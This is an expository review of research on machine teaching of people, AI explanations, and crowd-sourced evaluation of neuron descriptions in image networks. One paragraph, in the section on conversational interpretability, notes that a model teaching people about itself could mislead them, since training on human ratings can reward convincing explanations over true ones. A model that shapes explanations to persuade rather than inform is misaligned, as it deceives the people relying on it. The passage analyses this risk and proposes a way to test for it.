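In *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014) wanted to train Mechanical Turk workers before giving them pictures to label. Experts label a small teaching set, and a program called STRICT chooses pictures from it to teach the workers. The researchers hoped that workers who learned to classify this set would also do well on pictures that no expert had labelled.

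STRICT assumes that a worker holds one rule at a time. She sees a picture, gives an answer and then learns the correct label. If her rule gave the right answer, she keeps it. Otherwise she draws a new rule at random, with a preference for rules that fit the pictures so far. After she has seen the pictures in a set A, the probability that she holds rule h is

$$P(h \mid A) \propto P_0(h) \prod_{x \in A,\; h \text{ wrong on } x} \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\, y\, h(x)}}$$

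P₀ gives the probabilities before teaching. h(x) is positive if the rule classifies the picture as a butterfly and negative if it classifies it as a moth, and its size is the rule's confidence. The correct label y is 1 for a butterfly and −1 for a moth. Each mistake multiplies the rule's weight by a factor below 1/2. With α = 2, the value that Singla and colleagues used on Mechanical Turk, a confident mistake with y·h(x) = −1 leaves 12% of the weight, and a borderline one with y·h(x) = −0.2 leaves 40%. As α approaches infinity, the factor approaches zero, so any mistake eliminates the rule, as Goldman and Kearns assumed for their learner.

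Finding the smallest set of pictures that brings the worker's expected error below a given limit is NP-hard, so STRICT picks one picture at a time. For each candidate, it calculates how much weight every wrong rule would lose, multiplies each loss by that rule's error rate, and adds up the products. It shows the picture with the highest total and repeats the calculation. Singla and colleagues prove that this method needs at most a logarithmic factor more pictures than the smallest possible set for a stricter error limit.

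For example, suppose a worker is equally likely to hold the right rule or one of three wrong ones. Rule A mislabels 50% of all pictures, and rules B and C mislabel 30% each. Rule A confidently mislabels a typical butterfly, while B and C both narrowly mislabel an odd-looking moth. The butterfly scores 0.25 × 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.11 and the moth scores 2 × 0.25 × 0.60 × 0.3 = 0.09, so STRICT shows the butterfly. This lowers the worker's expected error from 27.5% to 21%, whereas the moth would have lowered it only to 26%. A teacher who assumed a single mistake eliminates a rule would have scored the butterfly at 0.125 and the moth at 0.15, and started with the moth.

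In the real sequences, STRICT began with easy pictures and moved on to harder ones, while the teacher that assumed perfect elimination began with hard ones. Most of the people who taught Khan and colleagues' robot also began with clear examples.

STRICT needs a list of the rules that workers might hold, which Singla and colleagues obtained from the crowd. Sixty workers labelled 160 photographs of butterflies and moths. Software then arranged the photographs on a two-dimensional map and drew a line for each worker, separating what that worker called butterflies from the rest. The list consisted of fifteen of these lines, plus the line that best fitted the true labels. STRICT therefore started from measured assumptions, though they came from workers other than those being taught, whereas Milli and colleagues had to guess at people's assumptions afterwards.

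The experiments covered butterflies, an endangered woodpecker, and two invented insects that differed in the size and colour of their heads. On all three tasks, workers taught by STRICT classified new pictures better than untaught workers (p = 0.01 for the butterflies and p < 0.001 for the others). The evidence that the choice of examples mattered is weaker. On the insects, STRICT did better than both random examples and the teacher that assumed perfect elimination (p = 0.05 for each). On the woodpeckers, it clearly beat that teacher (p = 0.002), but its advantage over random examples was not significant (p = 0.07). About 1,300 workers took part in the insect and woodpecker tasks, but each comparison between teaching methods used only four pairs of group averages, one per lesson length.

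### Showing where to look

A correct label doesn't show the worker which part of the picture matters. *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* (Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues, 2018) added a heat map that highlights the important regions, such as the white spots on a Queen butterfly's wings. The maps came from an image network trained on the same categories, so no expert had to draw them. The paper's program, EXPLAIN, extends STRICT by favouring pictures whose heat maps highlight a small, sharp region, on the assumption that these are easier to understand. It also favours typical pictures, because STRICT tended to choose outliers.

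Mechanical Turk workers studied 20 pictures and then classified 20 new ones without feedback. They had to tell apart five species of butterfly, three conditions of the retina in medical scans, or three handwritten Chinese characters. About 40 workers took part for each method and task. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

| | Random pictures | Random pictures with heat maps | STRICT | EXPLAIN |
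|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies (chance: 20%) | 65.2% | 67.3% | 65.0% | 68.3% |
| Retinal scans (chance: 33%) | 51.1% | 62.6% | 64.6% | 72.4% |
| Chinese characters (chance: 33%) | 47.1% | 58.9% | 51.9% | 46.4% |

The butterfly scores are so close that the differences may well be due to chance. On the retinal scans, adding heat maps to randomly chosen pictures helped about as much as choosing the pictures well, and doing both helped most. The scans were probably the least familiar pictures, and their neat alignment made the heat maps precise.

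On the Chinese characters, EXPLAIN did worse than random pictures with heat maps. Its fourth picture was an odd version of the character the workers had just seen, and most of them got it wrong. Everyone taught by EXPLAIN saw the same sequence, so one bad choice affected the whole group, whereas each worker in the random groups got a different sequence. The program had measured similarity with an image network's features. Mac Aodha and colleagues replaced these with a similarity map based on how 51 workers had grouped the characters, and rated the clarity of the heat maps by hand. EXPLAIN's score rose to 65.4%, the best for these characters. STRICT's score with the new similarity map was only 53.1%, so that map alone can't account for the improvement.

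EXPLAIN's learner model treats a clear heat map only as a reason to choose a picture, and doesn't represent what a worker learns from the map. *Near-Optimal Machine Teaching via Explanatory Teaching Sets* (Chen, Mac Aodha and colleagues, 2018) goes further by dividing the worker's rule into two parts, which determine what features she looks at and how she gets from those features to a label. An explanation then works as an extra label marking the features that matter, and can count against the way she directs her attention.

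In the 20 wolf photographs, a student who looks at the snow gets every answer right, so correct labels will never change her mind, but the extra label, a single arrow pointing to the muzzle, can. Chen and colleagues prove that the best teaching with labels alone can need arbitrarily many times more examples than the best teaching with explanations.

The program NOTES gave clear improvements with simulated students. Its advantage was smaller in five tasks on Mechanical Turk, where each worker was assigned to one of three methods, with around 30 workers per method. On average, NOTES ranked first or second of the three on every task. On one task with invented insects, people found it hard to see the small differences in size that the arrows pointed to.

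Both programs take their explanations from a model, even though they are supposed to teach the truth. If an image network had learned to recognise Queen butterflies by the flowers they sit on, its heat maps would highlight the flowers. The workers might then do well on test pictures from the same collection, even though they had learned the network's mistake.

### What trained workers gain as labellers

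Requesters train workers in the hope of getting better labels and, eventually, a better model. In *Crowd Teaching with Imperfect Labels*, Zhou, Nelakurthi and colleagues (2020) tested this using teacher models trained on flawed data. They deliberately reversed 15% of the labels in two collections of animal pictures and 25% in a collection of newsgroup messages, trained a model on each collection, and used the models to teach 61 graduate students.

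At each step, the student labelled an item, saw the model's prediction with an explanation, and could change the label. The program then showed only the highlighted parts of the item, asked how confident the student was, and kept the label only if the student was confident. Keeping only confident labels can help even if the student is less accurate overall than the original labels. For example, a student who knows wildcats well but not domestic cats can improve the collection by giving confident answers only for wildcats.

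Students who saw explanations improved more than students whose teacher gave only labels. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the models on the new labels, accuracy rose for the cats and the newsgroup messages but hardly changed for the dogs and their wild relatives, where the students had corrected few of the reversed labels on the items that affected the model most. Students can become much better at labelling easy pictures without improving the model, because difficult pictures near the boundary between the categories have more influence on it. Each collection had only about 20 students divided among three teaching methods, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

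### Lessons about the classifier

To teach people about the classifier instead, the teacher can replace the true labels with the classifier's answers. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, did this for ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. Their teacher chooses a set of examples τ with probability

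$$P_T(\tau \mid y^*, d^*) \propto f_L(y^* \mid d^*, \tau)$$

Here d* is the photograph that people have to judge and y* is the classifier's answer, right or wrong. The learner model f_L stands in for a person and gives the probability that someone who had seen the examples τ would arrive at y*. The equation is the teacher's half of the pair by Shafto, who also worked on this study, with a photograph added. For f_L, Yang and colleagues used ResNet-50, the same network that people were trying to understand, replacing only its last layer with one that could learn categories from a few examples.

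In one trial, the photograph showed a barn with a weathervane, and the classifier had labelled it "flagpole". Participants saw two example photographs of barns and two of flagpoles, with heat maps showing which parts had influenced the classifier. They then chose which of the two labels the classifier had given. Each person judged about 150 photographs, and the classifier was wrong on two thirds of them.

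The table compares 66 people who had the full explanation with 76 who had none. It also shows two imaginary participants, one who guesses and one who always recognises the true category and assumes that the classifier does too.

| | Correct predictions when the classifier was right | Correct predictions when it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Assuming the classifier is always right | 100% | 0% | 33% |
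| People without explanations | 85.3% | 32.5% | 49.8% |
| People with explanations | 78.9% | 44.0% | 55.0% |

Without explanations, people mostly assumed that the classifier would label an image as they would, which Yang and colleagues call belief projection. When the classifier was wrong, they predicted its label correctly 32.5% of the time, but they may have done so without expecting an error. Someone who mistakes a silky terrier for a Yorkshire terrier, and expects the classifier to give the same label, will be right whenever it makes the same mistake.

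The explanations made people expect more errors. People recognised 11.4 percentage points more of the classifier's mistakes, but 6.4 points fewer of its correct answers. The overall score rose because the test contained so many mistakes. If these rates stayed the same for a classifier that is right 90% of the time, the overall score would fall from 80% to 75%. The explanations would raise the score only for classifiers that are right less than about 64% of the time. They may still help someone whose job is to catch errors, but they didn't improve people's understanding of the classifier in every respect.

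Heat maps made it easier to recognise errors in familiar categories, while examples mainly helped people predict correct answers in unfamiliar ones. Anyone who knows barns can see from the heat map that the classifier's answer depended more on the weathervane than on the building. A person who doesn't know the two terriers can learn the difference from four photographs, but this teaches them about dogs rather than about the classifier. The program also had the classifier's answer when it chose the examples for each photograph, so the examples may have revealed it.

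Often a person only needs to know whether to rely on a model, not exactly what it will return. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2022) describes a way to choose examples that teach this. The method assumes a learner who remembers past cases. If a new case is close enough to a remembered one, the learner does what would have been right in the remembered case, and otherwise follows old habits. The teacher picks examples from the regions where those habits lead to the worst decisions.

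The method was tested on crowd workers who answered questions about texts with a program's help. During the lesson, the workers tried to write guidelines for when to rely on the program. Those who drew the right conclusions from the examples did better on the task. This is consistent with their having learned something useful, but workers weren't randomly assigned to draw the right conclusions. Careful readers may both write better guidelines and answer more questions correctly.

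### When a correct rule makes people worse

Teachers can also state a rule in words, if the model has learned one that fits into words. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, tested whether this helps people to play a game. They define the effect of an explanation as

$$E_{ex} = C_{ex} - C$$

where C is people's average accuracy on new problems after studying examples, and C_ex is their accuracy after studying the examples together with an explanation of the learned rules. An explanation is beneficial if the difference is positive and harmful if it is negative. The comparison is with people who work the problems out for themselves, so a harmful explanation leaves them worse off than no explanation at all.

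A program called MIPlain learned rules for winning noughts and crosses. The rules use the idea of a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. To win in one move, a player completes a line. To win in two, the player makes a move that gives them two pairs and leaves the opponent with none. To win in three, the player makes exactly one pair, which the opponent has to block, and chooses it so that the rule for winning in two then applies. All of these rules are correct, so if explaining them does harm, the reason can't be that the explanation is false.

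Ai and colleagues predicted that a rule would help only within a "cognitive window". It mustn't be too complex to learn, and it has to save effort compared with working out the move from the basic rules. They measure complexity by the number of programs that a learner would have to search through. For rules made of n clauses, they put this at

$$m^n\, p^{(1+j)n}$$

where m is the number of templates for a clause, p is the number of basic notions, and j is the largest number of conditions in a clause. With four templates, two basic notions and two conditions, each extra clause multiplies the number of programs by 32. Four clauses give about a million programs. The full rule for winning in three has seven, which gives about 34 billion. The rule for winning in one is simple enough to learn, but it saves no effort, because people already know that a completed line wins.

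In three preliminary trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, the explanations had no consistent effect, apparently because adults already played well and middle-school pupils were overwhelmed. Ai and colleagues therefore disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players take turns claiming nine territories and win by holding all three on one island or three with the same resource. Few people would notice that the winning combinations correspond exactly to the lines in noughts and crosses.

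Participants chose moves in 15 positions, practised on nine others, and then faced rotated or mirrored versions of the original 15. Everyone learned the correct answers during practice. Half also received explanations, in words and pictures, of why one move won and what went wrong after the other. The main analysis used 58 Mechanical Turk workers whose first scores were close to average, with 29 in each group.

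The explanations made no clear difference for wins in one move. For wins in two, workers with explanations did better than the others (p = 0.028). For wins in three, both groups had started at the same level, but the scores of the group with explanations fell (p = 0.005). These results match the prediction for all three kinds of position. A long rule may do harm because people remember only part of it. One participant, for instance, stopped the opponent from taking an island when a winning move was available.

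The evidence for the cognitive window is weaker than the evidence of harm. Ai and colleagues estimated how many clauses people can handle from the strategies that participants described in the same experiment. Crowd workers seemed to manage about two and students about four. The finding that the seven-clause rule exceeds this limit is therefore not an independent test. A second sample, of students, was far too small to test the limit reliably, with two people in one group and seven in the other.

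Workers who had received explanations wrote 37 descriptions of their strategy for winning in two, but only two of these descriptions covered the whole rule unambiguously. People can apparently play better after an explanation without being able to explain the rule to someone else.

### The order of lessons

If a long rule is harmful because people can't take it in at once, it might help to teach its parts first. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, tried this with sorting. Merge sort, a standard computer method, repeatedly combines two short sorted lists into a longer one. Participants had to arrange fruits by weight, using a scale that compared two at a time. Some learned to merge two sorted rows before learning to sort a mixed row, and others learned the two skills in the opposite order. Half of each group also saw explanations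 of merging, based on rules that a program had learned.

The analysis used only the 79 of 124 Mechanical Turk workers who scored near the average on a short reasoning test. Those who learned merging first were better at sorting in the final test (p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on either merging or sorting, although a modest effect could easily go undetected in groups of about 20 people.

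Forgetting may also explain the advantage of learning merging first. The sorting test came last for everyone, so people who practised sorting first had to do the merging lessons before being tested. Ai and colleagues also compared each person's sequence of weighings with known sorting methods. Among people who learned merging first without explanations, the share of sequences closest to merge sort rose from 2.5% in practice to 10% in the test. With explanations, it rose only from 0 to 2.5%, and the largest increase was in sequences closest to quicksort. So even when people improved, they didn't necessarily adopt the method that the lessons were built around.

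### Ideas that people don't have yet

The rules for noughts and crosses use concepts that people can grasp at once, such as a pair. A model may also have learned something for which people have no concept. Teaching it to them is the hard case, in which the student's prior belief in the rule is zero.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ideas that people could learn from AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for patterns that separate the lines of play it prefers from inferior ones. They kept a pattern only if it was unusual in human games and another network could learn it from selected positions. Grandmasters then tried to solve positions for the remaining patterns, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried new positions of the same kind. They generally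 did better after studying.

The grandmasters' result is a promising sign that chosen examples can convey an idea nobody has put into words. The evidence would be stronger if a second group of grandmasters had studied an equal number of ordinary AlphaZero positions, since strong players may learn from any of its games. Testing the examples on another network cannot replace testing them on people, because examples that teach a network may teach a person nothing.

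With a language model, the student can ask questions. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), Kim, Hewitt and colleagues propose that a model teach people about itself in conversation. The model would gradually work out what the person knows and adapt its explanations accordingly. It could also ask about the person's assumptions before choosing an example, which Milli and colleagues' teacher couldn't do.

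A teacher that knows its student well can also mislead the student more effectively, especially if the student trusts it to pick helpful examples. A model can do this without intending to deceive, since training on human ratings can reward explanations for being convincing. Kim and colleagues consider a cooperative model, and accept that conversation gives a less complete picture than inspecting the model's internals. A fair test of such a conversation would have the student predict the model's outputs on inputs the model did not choose.

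Another proposal is to invent words for what the model has learned. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it. They choose training examples that make the word stand for a property of answers, such as a certain length. People can then use the word in requests and see how it affects the answers.

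In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues also ask the model to describe a new word in ordinary language. To check the description, they substitute it for the word in a request and see whether the answers change in the same way. A description that is merely plausible should fail this check. However, they found ordinary words that had nearly the same effect as a new word, even though people would see no connection between them. A description made of such words could pass the check without teaching a reader anything.

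## Crowd labels for the inner units of a model

Labeling a unit inside a model means proposing a description, then checking whether it matches what the unit does. Crowd workers have done both. Checking is harder than it looks because a wrong description can fit every image a worker sees.

### From top images to written descriptions

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, trained an image network to recognise scenes and found that some of its units had come to detect objects in those scenes, although nobody had taught it what an object was. A unit that responds to beds helps the network recognise bedrooms, so training had produced one as a by-product. This gave researchers a reason to think that many units might detect things people could name.

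Workers who name a unit from the images that activate it most can use any words they like, so they may report something the researchers hadn't thought of. But their wording varies, so someone has to decide whether "snow", "winter" and "white ground" are one answer or three. A network also has thousands of units, and the answers for one network can't be reused for another.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this naming with matching. They started from a large set of images in which people had already labelled objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours, often pixel by pixel. For each unit, a program marks the places where the activation is above a threshold and compares them with the places that people labelled with a given concept. The score is the overlap divided by the total area that either one covers:

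$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

M contains the pixels where the unit is active, and L contains the pixels with the label. Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 pixels, people labelled 1,500 pixels as snow, and 700 pixels are in both groups. The two groups together cover 1,800 pixels, so the score is 700/1,800, or about 0.39. The unit gets the name of the concept with the highest score, if that score is high enough.

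People only have to label the images once, and the labels then work for any number of networks. But the method can't find a concept nobody labelled. If "snow" were missing from the collection, a snow detector might be named "white" or get no name at all.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units are the right things to name. Replacing the activations of two units with their sum and difference loses no information, so it isn't obvious why we should name the original units rather than these combinations. If random combinations of units matched human concepts just as well, the choice to name single units would be largely arbitrary. The follow-up paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), concludes that single units are significantly more interpretable than random combinations. That justifies looking at single units, although many of them may still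 respond to several unrelated things.

A 2022 method called MILAN returned to free-form descriptions. It trains a small network on descriptions that people have written, then uses the network to describe units that no person has looked at. Later methods use large language models to write the descriptions. MILAN and several of its successors work from the images that activate a unit most, as the crowd workers did.

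### Naming what a classifier looks at

Crowd labels can also explain a model's answers instead of its units. In *What do You Mean?*, Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021) start with a saliency map for each of a few hundred images, which highlights the pixels that most influenced the classifier's answer. Mechanical Turk workers draw boxes around the things in the highlighted areas and describe each one with a noun and an adjective, such as "cross" and "blue" for the cross on an ambulance. A program then corrects the spelling and groups words with similar meanings, so "tooth" and "teeth" count as one concept.

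The result is a table with a row for each image, a column for each concept, and a column for the classifier's answer. A statistical test identifies the concepts associated with particular answers, and Cramér's V measures the strength of each association from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). A researcher can also combine columns, for example to check whether vehicles with both a stripe and a flashing light are more likely to be classified as ambulances. This would be hard to judge by looking through highlighted images one by one.

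Balayn and colleagues tested the method on classifiers whose behavior they already knew. For one, they stamped a date on the pictures of one sex and a date and time on the pictures of the other, then trained the classifier to tell the sexes apart. "Hour" and "minute" had the strongest association with its predictions, with a Cramér's V of 0.93. For another, they retrained a network on pictures of lobsters, great white sharks and tench, a fish often photographed in an angler's hands. Its predictions were associated with parts of the animals, but also with water (0.70), faces (0.65), grass (0.58) and plates (0.35).

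These tests are good evidence for the statistics but not for the crowd's labels, because Balayn and colleagues labelled the highlighted areas themselves. They separately compared their labels with those of crowd workers. For the fish, the table based on the workers' labels showed most of the same background clues. But when a program matched the two lists at the finest level of detail, only 48% of the workers' concepts matched one on the researchers' list, and the workers' list covered only 61% of the concepts it should have contained.

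Balayn and colleagues attribute most of this to vocabulary. For instance, workers wrote "oyster" or "shrimp" where the researchers had written "shellfish". When the researchers merged their own concepts into broad ones, coverage rose to 100%, which fits this explanation, but the share of workers' concepts with a counterpart among the researchers' concepts rose only to 57%. Some workers also knew more than the researchers. They distinguished a shark's dorsal fin from its caudal fin, and named fish such as the muskellunge.

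Even perfect labels can't correct a misleading saliency map. In pictures stamped with dates and cities, "coat" came up as a weak clue (0.19), apparently because the stamps were always next to people's coats. More workers wouldn't have helped, since they would all have seen the same highlighted coat.

### Why the strongest activations are a poor test

Someone has to check a unit's description, however it was produced. In the usual crowd test, workers see the unit's top images and judge how well the description fits them. Suppose a collection has 10,000 images, of which 2,000 show animals, including 500 dogs, 50 of them dalmatians. A unit fires for every dog and nothing else, but slightly more strongly for dalmatians, so its top 50 images are all dalmatians.

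| Description | Top 50 images it fits | Images where the unit fires but the description doesn't fit | Images where the description fits but the unit doesn't fire | Correlation with firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmatian | 50 | 450 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Dog | 50 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Animal | 50 | 0 | 1,500 | 0.46 |

All three descriptions score perfectly on the top images. Workers asked to choose one would probably prefer "dalmatian", since it describes what they see most precisely, but it misses nine tenths of the images that activate the unit.

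It would also help to find images that fit the description and check whether they activate the unit. This would show that "animal" is too broad, but not that "dalmatian" is too narrow, because every dalmatian activates the unit. The overlap score doesn't necessarily solve the problem either, because it depends on the threshold. If the threshold is low enough to count every dog, "dog" scores 1 and "dalmatian" scores 0.1. If it is so high that only the dalmatians count, "dog" scores 0.1 and "dalmatian" scores 1.

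The image-choice experiments had a similar weakness, since people scored much lower when the test photographs were less extreme. A test that covers the whole collection avoids this weakness.

### Scoring a description on the whole collection

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, score a description by its correlation with the unit's activation over all the images:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{a_i-\mu_a}{\sigma_a}\cdot\frac{c_i-\mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

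Here a is the unit's activation on image i, and c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't. The means μ and standard deviations σ put them on a common scale. The score is 1 if a and c rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 if there is no linear relation between them. If the unit is either on or off, the formula gives the same number as Cramér's V, apart from the sign. The correlations for the dalmatian example come from this formula, with the unit treated as on or off.

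The activations take almost no compute, but people have to supply the values of c. Labelling 50,000 images for one description of one unit, with three workers per image, would cost about $600. A study of 1,000 descriptions would then cost $600,000.

A random sample of the images costs less to label but contains too few examples of a rare concept. If a researcher picks 180 of the 10,000 images at random, she can expect nine dogs and has a 40% chance of getting no dalmatians. Without any dalmatians, she cannot calculate a correlation for "dalmatian".

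The formula itself shows which images matter most. For the description "dog", each dog adds 19 to the sum and every other image adds only about 0.05. The 500 dogs therefore account for 95% of the total. Statisticians have shown that the most precise estimate comes from choosing images in proportion to the size of their contributions. Nobody knows the contributions before the labelling, so Oikarinen and colleagues have a cheap existing model, SigLIP, guess whether the concept is present. They call the method model-guided importance sampling. The chance of picking an image is

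$$q(x_i) = 0.8\, q_{\mathrm{SigLIP}}(x_i) + 0.2\cdot\frac{1}{N}$$

where q_SigLIP is proportional to the image's contribution according to SigLIP's guesses. The second part gives every image some chance of selection, in case SigLIP has overlooked it.

If SigLIP recognised every dog, about 139 of the 180 selected images would show dogs, far more than in a random sample. To correct for this, the calculation weights each image by its chance of selection in an ordinary random sample divided by its actual chance. Each dog image would then count as 0.065 of an image and every other image as 4.13. The weighted estimate is right on average, and in simulations it needed about one-thirteenth as many images as a random sample to reach the same accuracy.

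The saving depends on how well SigLIP identifies the concept. When SigLIP could identify a unit's concept almost perfectly, 180 chosen images gave a correlation that was off by 9% on average, compared with 68% for 180 random ones. When it did little better than chance, the error was about 27% for both. So the method saves little on concepts that SigLIP identifies poorly, which are also the ones where human judgement is hardest to replace.

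### Combining answers from unreliable workers

Workers also make mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues measured how often in a trial on ten units whose concepts came from ImageNet's own labels, which provided the correct answers. Nine Mechanical Turk workers looked at each of 600 images per unit, and about 23% of their answers were wrong.

This error rate does a lot of damage when a concept is rare. Suppose three workers look at each of the 10,000 images, each has a 23% chance of being wrong, and the majority decides whether the image shows a dog. The majority correctly accepts about 433 of the 500 dogs, but it also accepts about 1,276 of the other images because there are so many more of them. As a result, three quarters of the images labelled "dog" show something else, and the correct description gets a correlation of 0.42 instead of 1.

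A better method takes into account how rare the concept is. Let β be the probability that the concept is present before anyone has answered, and η the workers' error rate. If k of m workers say "yes", Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{present} \mid k) = \frac{\beta(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k}}{\beta(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k} + (1-\beta)\eta^k(1-\eta)^{m-k}}$$

With an error rate of 23% and a prior of 5%, three "yes" answers out of three give

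$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.77^3}{0.05 \times 0.77^3 + 0.95 \times 0.23^3} = 0.66$$

| "Yes" answers out of three | Majority vote | Probability with a 5% prior | Probability with a 50% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | absent | 0.1% | 2.6% |
| 1 | absent | 1.5% | 23% |
| 2 | present | 15% | 77% |
| 3 | present | 66% | 97% |

A majority vote treats the last two rows alike. This is reasonable if the concept is present in half of the images. But if it is present in one in twenty, and two of three workers answer "yes", it is much more likely that those two are wrong than that the third is. Oikarinen and colleagues use the probability itself as the value of c in the correlation, so they don't have to decide whether 15% counts as present. In the example with 500 dogs, this raises the score of the correct description from 0.42 to 0.58. Closing the rest of the gap would require more workers or more accurate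 ones.

The 5% prior is a rough guess, and it is probably too low for the images workers see, since the sampling favours those that contain the concept. But in the trial, priors between 2% and 20% worked about equally well, partly because multiplying all the values of c by the same number doesn't change a correlation.

A second version of the method uses SigLIP's guess for each image as the prior. If SigLIP gives a 50% chance that a picture shows a dog, two "yes" answers raise it to 77%. If SigLIP gives 1%, the same two answers raise it only to about 3%. This version reached a given accuracy with 2 to 10 times fewer workers than the best simple method, but its scores depend on SigLIP as well as on people.

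Combining the sampling with the Bayesian method cuts the cost by a factor of about 40, roughly 13 from choosing images and 3 from needing fewer answers. An earlier version of the paper, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), claimed a factor of 150, but it had estimated an error rate of only 13%, from five units with clear concepts such as "lizard". The difference between 13% and 23% suggests that an error rate measured on one set of concepts may not hold for another.

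### When some workers are better than others

The formula assumes that all workers are equally reliable. Dawid and Skene's method instead estimates each worker's reliability along with the answers.

Suppose Ann is wrong 5% of the time and Bob and Carl are each wrong 32% of the time, so the average error rate is still 23%. With a prior of 5%, the simple formula gives a 15% probability that "yes" is correct whenever any two of the three say "yes". Using their individual error rates, the probability is 50% if Ann and Bob say "yes" and Carl says "no", but about 1% if Bob and Carl say "yes" and Ann says "no".

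Dawid and Skene also distinguish the error of saying "yes" when the concept is absent from that of saying "no" when it is present. In the task that Oikarinen and colleagues used, workers saw 15 images and selected the ones that contained the concept. If the concept appears in 5% of images, a worker who selects nothing is wrong on only 5% of them, which makes him look as reliable as Ann. But he answers "no" whether or not the concept is present, so once the method has estimated both of his error rates, his answers have no effect on the result.

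A single task of 15 images, in which the concept may appear once or twice, reveals very little about how often a worker would miss it. Oikarinen and colleagues tried letting the error rate vary between images and concepts instead of between workers. This did slightly worse than using a single rate, perhaps because even nine answers per image are too few to estimate how hard each image is.

No version of this method can detect a mistake that most workers share. If nearly everyone labels a husky as a wolf, the few who label it correctly will look unreliable, and the method will give their answers less weight.

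### What the ratings showed

The main study used two networks trained on ImageNet, ResNet-50 and the newer ViT-B-16. Oikarinen and colleagues picked 100 units from a late layer of each and collected one description per unit from each of five automatic methods. Three workers rated 180 images for each of the 1,000 unit-description pairs. These 540,000 ratings cost $2,160. Equally accurate results from random images and majority votes would have cost about $90,000. Workers earned 5 cents per task, which took about 15 seconds, or roughly $12 an hour.

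Linear Explanations, which ranked first, looks for concepts that fit the whole range of a unit's activation. It can describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as three times "dog" plus two times "cat", but the study allowed it only one concept. CLIP-Dissect uses a model that links images to text, and INVERT uses labels that people have already given to images. Describe-and-Dissect uses language models to write a description from the images that activate the unit most. MAIA also uses a language model, and it can generate or edit images to test possible descriptions. The table gives each method's average correlation under two priors, 5% for every image and SigLIP's predictions.

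| | ResNet-50, 5% prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B-16, 5% prior | ViT-B-16, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| INVERT | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| MAIA | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

Linear Explanations leads in every column, but the size of its lead depends on the prior. Its advantage over CLIP-Dissect is statistically significant for both networks with the SigLIP prior (p = 0.002 and p = 0.004), but for neither with the 5% prior (p = 0.06 and p = 0.43). Linear Explanations used SigLIP's labels to find its descriptions, so a test that also uses SigLIP may favour it.

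A separate test partly addresses this worry by checking whether a method's descriptions help someone find a unit that recognises a new category, as good descriptions should. For each category in three other image collections, the researchers picked the ResNet-50 unit whose description was closest to the category's name and measured how well the unit recognised that category. Units found through Linear Explanations did best on two collections and tied with CLIP-Dissect on the third.

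The methods based on language models did no better than the simpler ones. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, these methods often made the "dalmatian" mistake of describing a unit too specifically because they concentrated on its strongest activations. The quality of the descriptions also varied a lot. MAIA produced some of the best, such as "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature" for one unit, but for others it returned only "Undetermined Selectivity".

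Even the best average is only about 0.2. In the collection with 500 dogs, a description of the dog unit would score 0.2 if it fitted 21 of the dogs and nothing else, missing 96% of the images that activate the unit. It would also score 0.2 if it fitted all the dogs and about 5,200 other images that don't activate the unit.

Careless answers account for some of this, but probably not most of it. In the trial with known labels, correlations from the same number of images and workers were off by 20% to 25% on average. When SigLIP did all the rating instead of workers, the best method still reached only 0.24 for ResNet-50 and 0.30 for ViT-B-16. A yes-or-no concept also can't match an activation that varies in strength, so even an ideal description would score below 1.

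Many units don't fit a single concept. One unit in ResNet-50 responds to both trains and invertebrates. If it fired equally often for each, "train" could score at most about 0.7. Letting Linear Explanations combine several concepts (between four and five on average) raised its score for ResNet-50 from 0.24 to 0.38, with SigLIP as the rater. Several units in ViT-B-16, however, scored above 0.5, including one that seems to fire only for ibexes and mountain goats.

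A low score may therefore come from a poor description or from a unit that has no good one. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, raise the same problem for the features of sparse autoencoders. Researchers usually have a program write one sentence about each feature and then test whether a language model can predict the feature's activity from that sentence. The score depends on both the quality of the sentence and the clarity of the feature. Paulo and Belrose want to measure clarity without writing a sentence, as the image-choice experiments did for units in image networks.

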